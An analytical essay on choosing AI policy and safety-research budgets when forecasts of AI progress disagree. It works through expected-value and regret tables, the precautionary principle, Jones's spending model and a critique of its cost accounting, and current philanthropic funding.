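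Weak political will is a more practical problem. Both the EU and the US are struggling to fill critical AI posts. Winter and Bullock observe that almost everyone publicly supports more evaluation, but bills to write it into federal law have had no serious chance of passing. They reply that their proposals are still more realistic than a treaty against frontier AI development or a moratorium on data centres, and they point to the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws show that governments will accept the least demanding part of the programme. No government has approached the almost unlimited effort that the argument implies, and better information will not help much if officials are unwilling to act on it.

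The strategy is most likely to fail if AI advances quickly, because if institutions take years to build and transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, most of them will not be ready. Sarma and colleagues say that much of their own agenda would not be ready in time either, and conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. Reporting duties and whistleblower protections could still take effect in time because they need little new administration, but governments probably could not build a well-staffed regulator by then. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may eventually not be enough, and that governments may then need substantive rules. Their essay appeared in April, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027. People who find the 2027 forecasts credible therefore have a stronger case for adopting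 some binding limits now, while the evidence is incomplete, than Winter and Bullock allow.

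## How can a policy be chosen when the probabilities are disputed?

A government has to choose one policy even when its advisers' forecasts differ. The usual method is to compare expected values. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each policy, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. A 10% chance of losing 50 therefore counts the same as a certain loss of 5. Most cost-benefit analysis works this way, as does the economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

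The illustrative table below shows the losses, in arbitrary units, from three policies in three possible worlds, in which AI progress stalls, is gradual or is rapid. Waiting means adopting no new policy, building capacity means hiring evaluators and requiring reports, and restricting means limiting what developers may train or release. Three advisers agree on the losses but not on the probabilities of the three worlds. The sceptic gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% respectively, the moderate gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the adviser with short timelines gives 20%, 30% and 50%.

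| Policy | Loss if AI stalls | Loss if progress is gradual | Loss if progress is rapid | Expected loss: sceptic | Expected loss: moderate | Expected loss: short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | **3.6** | 16 | 56 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 10 | 45 | 6.2 | **10.5** | 26.5 |
| Restrict | 30 | 25 | 20 | 29.4 | 27.5 | **23.5** |

The moderate's figure for waiting, for example, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 16. The sceptic should recommend waiting, the moderate should recommend building capacity, and the adviser with short timelines should recommend restricting.

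### How much of the disagreement matters

Suppose for simplicity that AI will either stall or progress rapidly, and that *p* is the chance of rapid progress. The expected loss is then 100*p* from waiting, 5 + 40*p* from building and 30 − 10*p* from restricting. Building is better than waiting when *p* is above 8.3%, and better than restricting when *p* is below 50%. Economists call these thresholds break-even probabilities. Two advisers who put the chance at 10% and 45% should both choose building, even though one estimate is more than four times the other. If there is also a 30% chance of gradual progress, building is best when *p* is between 0.8% and 44%, which is a slightly wider range.

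Some choices can be made without probabilities. In *'We simply do not know'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. More generally, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another dominates it, meaning that the other does at least as well in every possible world and better in some (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*).

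No policy in the table dominates another, but changing one figure could alter that. Suppose restrictions pushed development towards less careful actors, so that the loss from restricting under rapid progress was 60 instead of 20. Building would then be better than restricting in all three worlds, so no forecast could justify restricting. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI might make catastrophes more likely. Two people who share a forecast can therefore still disagree about restrictions, because they expect them to have opposite effects.

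### Are estimates of AI risk good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities, most fully in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a reference class, a record of similar past cases. A poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. Astronomers combine the two methods to estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, using physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts they have observed. They argue that nobody has a useful reference class or a precise model for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only forecasters' personal judgement.

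Those judgements vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from about zero to 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that forecasters' track records are almost no help to a government deciding whose estimates of rare events to rely on. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

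Errors of this kind can determine the result of an expected-value calculation. Some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives. If every loss under rapid progress in the two-world example were a thousand times larger, restricting would be better than building if the chance of rapid progress exceeded about 0.1%, so even the sceptic should restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

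The objection applies much more to forecasts of extinction than to forecasts of AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. The three worlds in the table are defined by capabilities, so their probabilities are of this more defensible kind, though a forecast for 2040 is much harder to check than one for next year. The table still depends on the extinction estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, because the loss of 100 for waiting under rapid progress has to include some allowance for catastrophe.

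Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible", or who says that restrictions would increase it, is assuming something about what is likely to happen. Stating a number makes that assumption easier to examine, because people interpret words like "unlikely" very differently. Hickman adds that forecasts of unusual events can be informative. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, this is a single success, and forecasters have far better past cases to draw on for wars than for extinction.

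The economist Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, made a similar argument, that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a government that waits in the two-world example is acting as if the chance of rapid progress were below 8.3%. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would think of acting on it.

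Sunstein is right that a probability inferred from a choice is not evidence about the world. The inference also holds only if the government chooses by expected value, and it gives a range rather than a single number. But a modest version of Hickman's point still holds. An official who opposes building capacity should be willing to say that rapid progress is less likely than 8.3%, that the losses in the table are wrong, or that the choice should follow a rule other than expected value. Critics can test any of these answers more easily than a refusal to estimate.

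### What should disagreement do to a forecast?

Each adviser knows that other well-informed people have reached different conclusions. Philosophers study this situation as *peer disagreement*. In their standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Many philosophers think each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. On this "equal weight" view, if one person gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and an equally reliable person gives it 0.3, both should move to 0.5.

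The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill, one getting $43 and the other $45. It points out that they should divide their confidence between the two answers rather than settle on $44, which neither has any reason to think is correct. Likewise, when forecasts give different dates for an AI capability, people should divide their confidence between the dates rather than adopt the midpoint.

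Other philosophers defend keeping one's own view when others disagree. Peter van Inwagen argues that a person may have evidence or insight that they cannot pass on. The usual reply is that the other person may have some too. In AI, though, one side can have evidence that the other lacks, since METR's staff saw evidence at Anthropic that outsiders cannot see. Thomas Kelly adds that if two people have formed their opinions from the same evidence, treating the second opinion as further evidence counts the same data twice. AI forecasts that share the METR assessment as a source carry the same risk of double counting.

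Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who advised the British government, disagreed about how deadly the disease was and whether severe measures would save many lives in the long run. *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin) suggests that the right response to such disagreements depends on whether more evidence is coming. People who can't gather more evidence should usually compromise, but while research continues, it can be better for each side to pursue its own view, because a field that agrees too early may agree on something false. This suggests that AI researchers with rival models should keep developing them, while a minister who has to decide this year should give weight to each.

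The simplest method is to average the disputed probabilities. Averaging the three advisers' forecasts gives rapid progress a chance of about 21%, and expected losses of 25.2 from waiting, 14.4 from building and 26.8 from restricting. Building has by far the lowest expected loss, although two of the three advisers recommended something else.

The method of averaging can matter as much as the forecasts. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A simple average is 10.1%. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds and takes the square root of their product, which gives a probability of 1.7%. If these were estimates of the chance of rapid progress in the two-world example,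 the simple average would favour building and the other method would favour waiting. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* uses a geometric mean. Its author considers the odds method a sound default but concedes that there is a reasonable argument for simple averages. A simple average seems better here, because if a government thinks that one of two rival models is right and cannot tell which, its overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by its confidence in each model.

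Averaging forecasts does not make them accurate, because forecasters may share the same biases. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Manski discusses a similar problem with averaging the predictions of climate models. Under common measures of error, the error of the average prediction is never larger than the average error of the individual predictions. This follows from algebra, so it does not show that the models represent the climate accurately.

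Ord's essay for Forethought argues for a broad distribution, essentially by giving competing forecasts equal weight. He thinks simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach. He warns officials against choosing whichever credible timeline they like best, which he compares to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for the most likely date is also a mistake. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later, so a government that prepared only for the next term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

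### Rules that need no probabilities

Governments that find no set of probabilities credible can use other rules. One is *maximin*, which selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the table are 100 from waiting, 45 from building and 30 from restricting, so maximin selects restricting.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each policy's outcome in each possible world with the best outcome the government could have achieved in that world. The gap between the two is the policy's regret. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret, across all the worlds considered, is smallest. In the example, that policy is building capacity.

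| Policy | Regret if AI stalls | Regret if progress is gradual | Regret if progress is rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 0 | 25 | **25** |
| Restrict | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

Climate economists, who also have to work with rival models, already use this rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) evaluates candidate policies in 100 possible states of the world and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative for climate policy and minimax regret as less so.

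The emissions study also tests minimising the *average* regret. This gives the same answer as minimising the expected loss with all the worlds treated as equally likely, so it is not neutral. In the example it favours building, with an average loss of 20 against 25 for restricting. Sunstein calls equal probabilities arbitrary, because having no information about several outcomes is no reason to think them equally likely. The answer also depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If the analyst splits rapid progress into two worlds with the same losses, one led by American companies and one by Chinese companies, rapid progress gets half the weight instead of a third, and restricting comes out best.

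Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding a policy can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes halting AI development altogether, with losses of 60, 50 and 5 in the three worlds. The rule would never select this policy, because its regret if AI stalls is 60. But halting has the lowest loss under rapid progress, so adding it raises the regret from building in that world from 25 to 40. The largest regret from restricting is still 30, so the rule now recommends restricting, although the losses from building and restricting have not changed. An advocate could therefore influence the result by proposing an extreme policy.

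Manski shows that a planner who minimises regret will often want to diversify. Doctors who don't know which of two treatments is better can give one to some patients and the other to the rest. Similarly, a government that could put 60% of its effort into building and 40% into restricting would cut its largest regret from 25 to 15, if losses are proportional to the split. It can divide a budget this way or set different rules for different sectors, but it can't split the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can copy once it is out.

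All these rules cover only the scenarios the analyst has thought of. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain. He favours methods such as Robust Decision Making, which looks for policies that work acceptably across many futures.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle applies similar thinking to law. In its weak form, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. In its strong form, nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous technology until they have shown that it is safe. The strong form requires restriction, while the weak form only rules out one reason for waiting and is compatible with either of the other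 policies in the table. There are many versions between the two. The online notes *Precautionary Principle* outline a framework by the philosopher Neil Manson that distinguishes them by how bad the harm must be and how much evidence for it is needed.

An essay published by Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a precautionary, maximin approach. It argues that governments should regulate if doing so would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even if they cannot yet quantify the costs and benefits. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024), however, argues that frameworks built on this principle suit older AI systems better than large language models, and it recommends separate rules for specific applications.

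Sunstein, drawing on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, gives the most useful account of when maximin is reasonable. It is reasonable when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that people could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Advanced AI arguably meets every condition except the one about gains. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and income. In the table, restricting instead of building reduces the worst loss by 15 but adds 25 to the loss if AI stalls.

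A society that tried to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could also spend all its resources on the first few and have none left for less extreme but much more likely dangers. A further problem with the strong principle is that restrictions can themselves cause disasters. If heavy regulation of nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, as Winter and Bullock argue, a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have had to prohibit both the reactors and the rules that stopped them.

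Past warnings are also a reason for some humility. Gardiner used genetically modified crops as an example of a risk that justified precaution, and Elster used nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, but he still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is genuinely possible, nobody knows its probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

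### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas (2000) applied the idea to tests of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, harm animals. Too many false positives would lead governments to regulate the chemicals too strictly, and too many false negatives would lead them to regulate too leniently.

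Some policies need a higher probability of rapid progress to justify them than others. In the two-world example, building capacity wastes 5 if AI stalls, while failing to build adds 55 to the losses if progress is rapid. Building is therefore worthwhile once the chance of rapid progress exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 55), or 8.3%. Restricting when the government should only have built adds 25 to the losses, and so does only building when it should have restricted, so restricting is worthwhile only above 50%. The evidence of rapid progress should therefore be judged separately for each policy, because the same forecast can be ample reason to fund a testing laboratory but far too weak a reason to require licences.

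The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Manski's approach is similar, since it lets a government consider every credible theory without accepting one of them. This helps, but forecasters make judgements long before they have a probability to report. The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, depended on whose models the analysts counted. Forecasters may lean towards the higher figure if they most fear missing an acceleration, or the lower if they most fear a false alarm. Publishing both figures lets readers apply their own standard.

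### May a state restrict freedom on a disputed forecast?

Even if a restriction has the lowest expected loss, a government may have no right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI limits freedom, whereas publicly funding defences against AI risks limits it far less or not at all. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority by acting on reasons that would not convince anyone who did not share the bill's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

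The example can include this by counting lost legitimacy as a harm of restricting. If this harm adds 10 to the loss from restricting in every world, restricting is better than building only when the chance of rapid progress is above 70%, instead of 50%. If it adds 25, restricting is never better. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on such a harm.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also weakens their own argument. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk is also a forecast that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Lawfare's essay adds that regulation is often appropriate in areas where nobody can fully quantify the risk.

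The principle protects other people as well as developers. A company that releases a dangerous model because it believes the model is safe exposes others to a risk they did not agree to take, and they may reasonably reject that belief too. If the government does nothing, they bear the risk anyway. This reply is persuasive when the danger falls on third parties, as it would with a model that helped people make biological weapons. It gives the state much less reason to limit what adults do with AI at their own risk.

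Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better as a demand for stronger justification than as a ban on acting under uncertainty. Reporting requirements can meet that demand fairly easily, because even people who reject a forecast of rapid progress can see that the reports would help to show who is right. A licensing law based only on that forecast will be hard to justify to them. It would be easier to justify if it took effect when a system had demonstrated a dangerous ability, because sceptics would then have to accept a test result rather than a prediction.

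## How much should be spent on safety research, and for which arrival dates?

When forecasts are disputed, a government can justify funding safety research more easily than requiring licences, but it still has to decide how much to spend and whether to fund work that will be ready next year or in 2040.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to answer the question in his title with standard economics. He starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. In a large survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the response to Covid was roughly proportionate, a comparable effort on AI looks reasonable. Jones puts little weight on this analogy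 because few people think 4% was the ideal amount, so he builds a model instead.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. This estimate assumes that spending could eliminate the risk entirely.

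In the model, a representative person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*, which falls as *x* rises. Otherwise the person enjoys a future worth *V*, discounted by a factor *β* because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to maximize *u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*)*βV*, where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption.

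At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good in reducing risk as it would have done in the shops. In symbols, *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*, where the dashes mark the effect of one more dollar. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The first factor on the right, *η*, is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third, *v*, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones uses what he regards as low values for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%), which makes the product 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

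This rough version treats effectiveness as a fixed number, but Jones's full calculation assumes that spending has diminishing returns. The risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The calculation also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years. Someone who is 40 now will then have 30 years left instead of 40, and with discounting, that remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption.

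| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future people, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

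Better safety research methods can reduce the amount worth spending. If spending a year's GDP on the research would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than at the baseline, because a smaller budget removes most of that risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was so small, or spending reduced it so little, that even the first dollar was worth more as consumption.

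Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop transformative AI at all.

### Adding the chance that dangerous AI arrives

Jones's 1% risk is the chance that dangerous AI arrives within the decade, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. People disagree about each of these separately. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 5%, a 20% chance of arrival gives a total risk of 1% and, in Jones's equation, spending of 15.8% of GDP. Lowering the chance of arrival to 10% reduces the risk to 0.5% and spending to 8.3%.

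At the baseline values, the best amount to spend falls to zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, which corresponds to an arrival chance of about 5%. On these figures, someone who thinks dangerous AI has a 4% chance of arriving within ten years should spend nothing on preventing it, while someone who thinks the chance is 10% should spend twice the share of GDP that the country gave up for Covid. Few people could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other.

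A more serious difficulty is that the percentages in the table seem much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Jones values the removal of *all* the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and this spending removes two thirds of it, so it costs far more than it is worth. The equation includes ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but effectively only one year when calculating the cost, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption and the spending in decades of income.

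In the baseline case from slides Jones presented in August 2025, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If lives are valued at $10 million each, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person.

If the calculation includes all ten years of spending, each risk must be ten times as large to justify the same share of GDP. The next table shows both versions of the calculation for different chances that dangerous AI arrives, again assuming a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does.

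| Chance of arrival within ten years | Total risk | Best share, Jones's equation | Best share, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 20% | 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |

In the corrected version, whether to spend depends heavily on the forecast. Spending becomes worthwhile when the chance of arrival reaches about 47%. Toby Ord's distribution implies a chance close to that for the next decade or so, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a far lower one. Roughly four fifths of the random runs would give zero spending, up from a third. If the spending is to last a decade, the rough formula needs the same adjustment, which lowers its result from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year, or some $55 billion a year for the United States.

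The zeros result from assuming that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, and that there are no especially good opportunities at the start. They don't show that safety research is a waste of money. Under these assumptions, the first billion dollars removes about one part in 45,000 of the removable risk. If early spending were two and a half times as effective, a 1% risk would justify some spending, and the best projects in a young field are likely to be much more effective than the average use of $31 trillion.

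A simpler calculation avoids the problem. There are about 340 million Americans, so if each life is valued at $10 million, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of their all being killed by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending must remove about 1/340 of it. A $10 billion programme would need to remove 1/3,400. These requirements are modest, and they support the more cautious claim in Jones's slides that about $100 billion is easy to justify. They don't justify spending 8% or 16% of GDP, because the spending would have to remain effective at a scale nobody has tried.

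### Does money reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Researchers can show that a technique makes a particular model behave better, but they can't show how much this changes the odds of an event that has never happened.

Models can at least show what has to be true for the money to help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. When the company moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These effects are much larger than any Jones assumes, but they follow from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety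 knowledge accumulates and how much it reduces the danger, so neither they nor Jones's more pessimistic figures are evidence of how well research works.

Gan's paper is more useful on where the resources should come from. Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but deprives customers of later improvements. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. In the baseline, taking it only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. A company might therefore get most of the benefit without slowing its capability research, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

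Some safety research may also speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product, and a large public programme may draw investors' attention to how powerful the technology could become. Gan finds that committing resources before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, except where safety work also advances capabilities. Funders therefore have to judge whether each project would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and they cannot do this with a model of total spending.

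Spending in Jones's model also covers more than researchers' pay. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up for Covid never passed through a government budget. A country could likewise bear much of the cost of reducing AI risk by developing AI more slowly or limiting it to narrow medical systems, which Jones lists as possible strategies. A target of 1% of GDP for all mitigation would therefore not imply that laboratories could usefully spend that much on safety researchers.

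### Do small probabilities prove too much?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about Pascal's wager applies to safety budgets too. An advocate who wants a higher budget only has to suggest a slightly higher probability, which no one can prove wrong.

Asteroids are a good test case because astronomers understand the risk and governments already spend money on it. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones, cites NASA's estimate that an asteroid that could cause civilisation to collapse strikes about once every 700,000 years. If such an impact killed every American, eliminating the risk would be worth about $5 billion a year at $10 million per life. That is many times the roughly $300 million the United States spent on planetary defence in 2025, but not an absurd sum. If the calculation counts only people now alive, a small enough probability justifies only a small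 budget.

The result changes if the calculation also counts everyone who might ever live. With a trillion future people valued in the same way, preventing that asteroid would be worth about $14 trillion a year, nearly half of US GDP. Very few people would accept this figure, and the same reasoning would apply to every other threat to humanity's survival. Jones avoids this problem by leaving future people out of his main results, and where he includes them, he counts only as many as are alive today. The objection is therefore fairly weak against Jones, though it is strong against arguments that rest on the number of people who might live in the distant future.

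Chevalier doubts even the value that Jones assigns to the lives of people alive today. She generously estimates that the US has spent a total of $3 billion on planetary defence. From that figure and the resulting fall in risk, she calculates that the government acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. One explanation is that people do not regard extinction as the sum of individual deaths. If so, a $100 billion AI programme would need to lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile, rather than 0.003.

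The low spending may reflect politics more than values. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of large near-Earth objects by 2020, but then largely failed to fund the search. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters struggle to judge very unlikely events, and will struggle more with AI, where even the probability is a matter of opinion.

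She also points out that a country cannot easily keep the benefits to itself. A country that bought Covid vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, so each government is tempted to let the others pay. AI companies have a similar incentive. As Jones told Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. He suggests that governments could tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise money from the firms that create the danger, but a country that imposed it alone would still be paying for everyone else's safety.

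### What funders spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists about $550 million in philanthropic funding for the field in 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025, is expected to provide $250 million of the 2026 total. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 entries are projections from half a year's grants. The totals also exclude spending by governments and AI companies, for which no good overall figure exists.

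Even so, the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.006% of US GDP. Jones's 1% would be more than $310 billion a year, around 170 times as much. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made $496.7 billion of capital investments in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly 280 times what the philanthropists expect to give in the whole year. That figure includes some investment unrelated to AI, because the companies' accounts do not separate AI data centres from others. Companies and governments could be spending many times more on safety than philanthropists without closing these gaps.

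Philanthropists may soon have far more to give. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets that could support $37–100 billion of giving a year, though only part of that giving would go to AI safety. Much of this wealth is in shares of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two stock-market listings. One of the two companies, Anthropic, has since gone public.

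The field probably couldn't use tens of billions well, because training a researcher takes years and somebody has to judge each grant application. In a spending model from 2022, Tristan Cook guessed that doubling the money for research in a given year produces about 1.23 times as much progress. If that held at any scale, spending 170 times as much would produce less than five times as much progress. Cook thought about some of the model's inputs for only five minutes, so the estimate deserves little trust, but most grantmakers would recognise the pattern of diminishing returns.

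AI may loosen this limit. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) notes that once an AI system can do a research job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without finding or training them. The bottleneck would then be computing power, which money could buy. This would help only while the systems are both capable enough to do safety research and safe enough to trust with it, and nobody knows whether that period will last years or weeks.

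This evidence points to spending much more than $1.8 billion a year, and raising the amount as quickly as funders can find good projects. It does not show that spending $310 billion a year would be sensible. The strongest case is for spending now on the field's capacity, for example by hiring grant-makers and training researchers, but the value of doing so depends on how much time is left.

### The case for preparing for early arrival

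Governments, companies and researchers will be least prepared for transformative AI if it comes in the next few years. In an essay for Forethought, Ord therefore recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this.

Each person's work also counts for more in an early scenario, because few others will have had time to join the field. The people now working on AI safety know the leading developers well, and many work for them, so their ideas have a fair chance of being used in the systems that matter. They also have a better idea of what those systems will be like than they would for systems built much later. Research on today's language models will probably apply to an AI built in 2027, but may be of little use for one built on unknown principles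 in 2045.

A plan for early arrival can also be changed if advanced AI arrives later. Researchers who rush to prepare for 2028 can turn to slower projects in 2029, whereas people who started a ten-year project cannot go back and prepare for 2028. But a ten-year project postponed until 2029 will not be finished until 2039, so work for later dates can wait only if enough time will remain to finish it.

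### The case for leaving room for late arrival

More time lets resources grow. Forethought estimates that the community that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Knowledge also accumulates, and some of the most useful contributions start slowly. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what that meant. Several governments now compete to hire people who work in the field.

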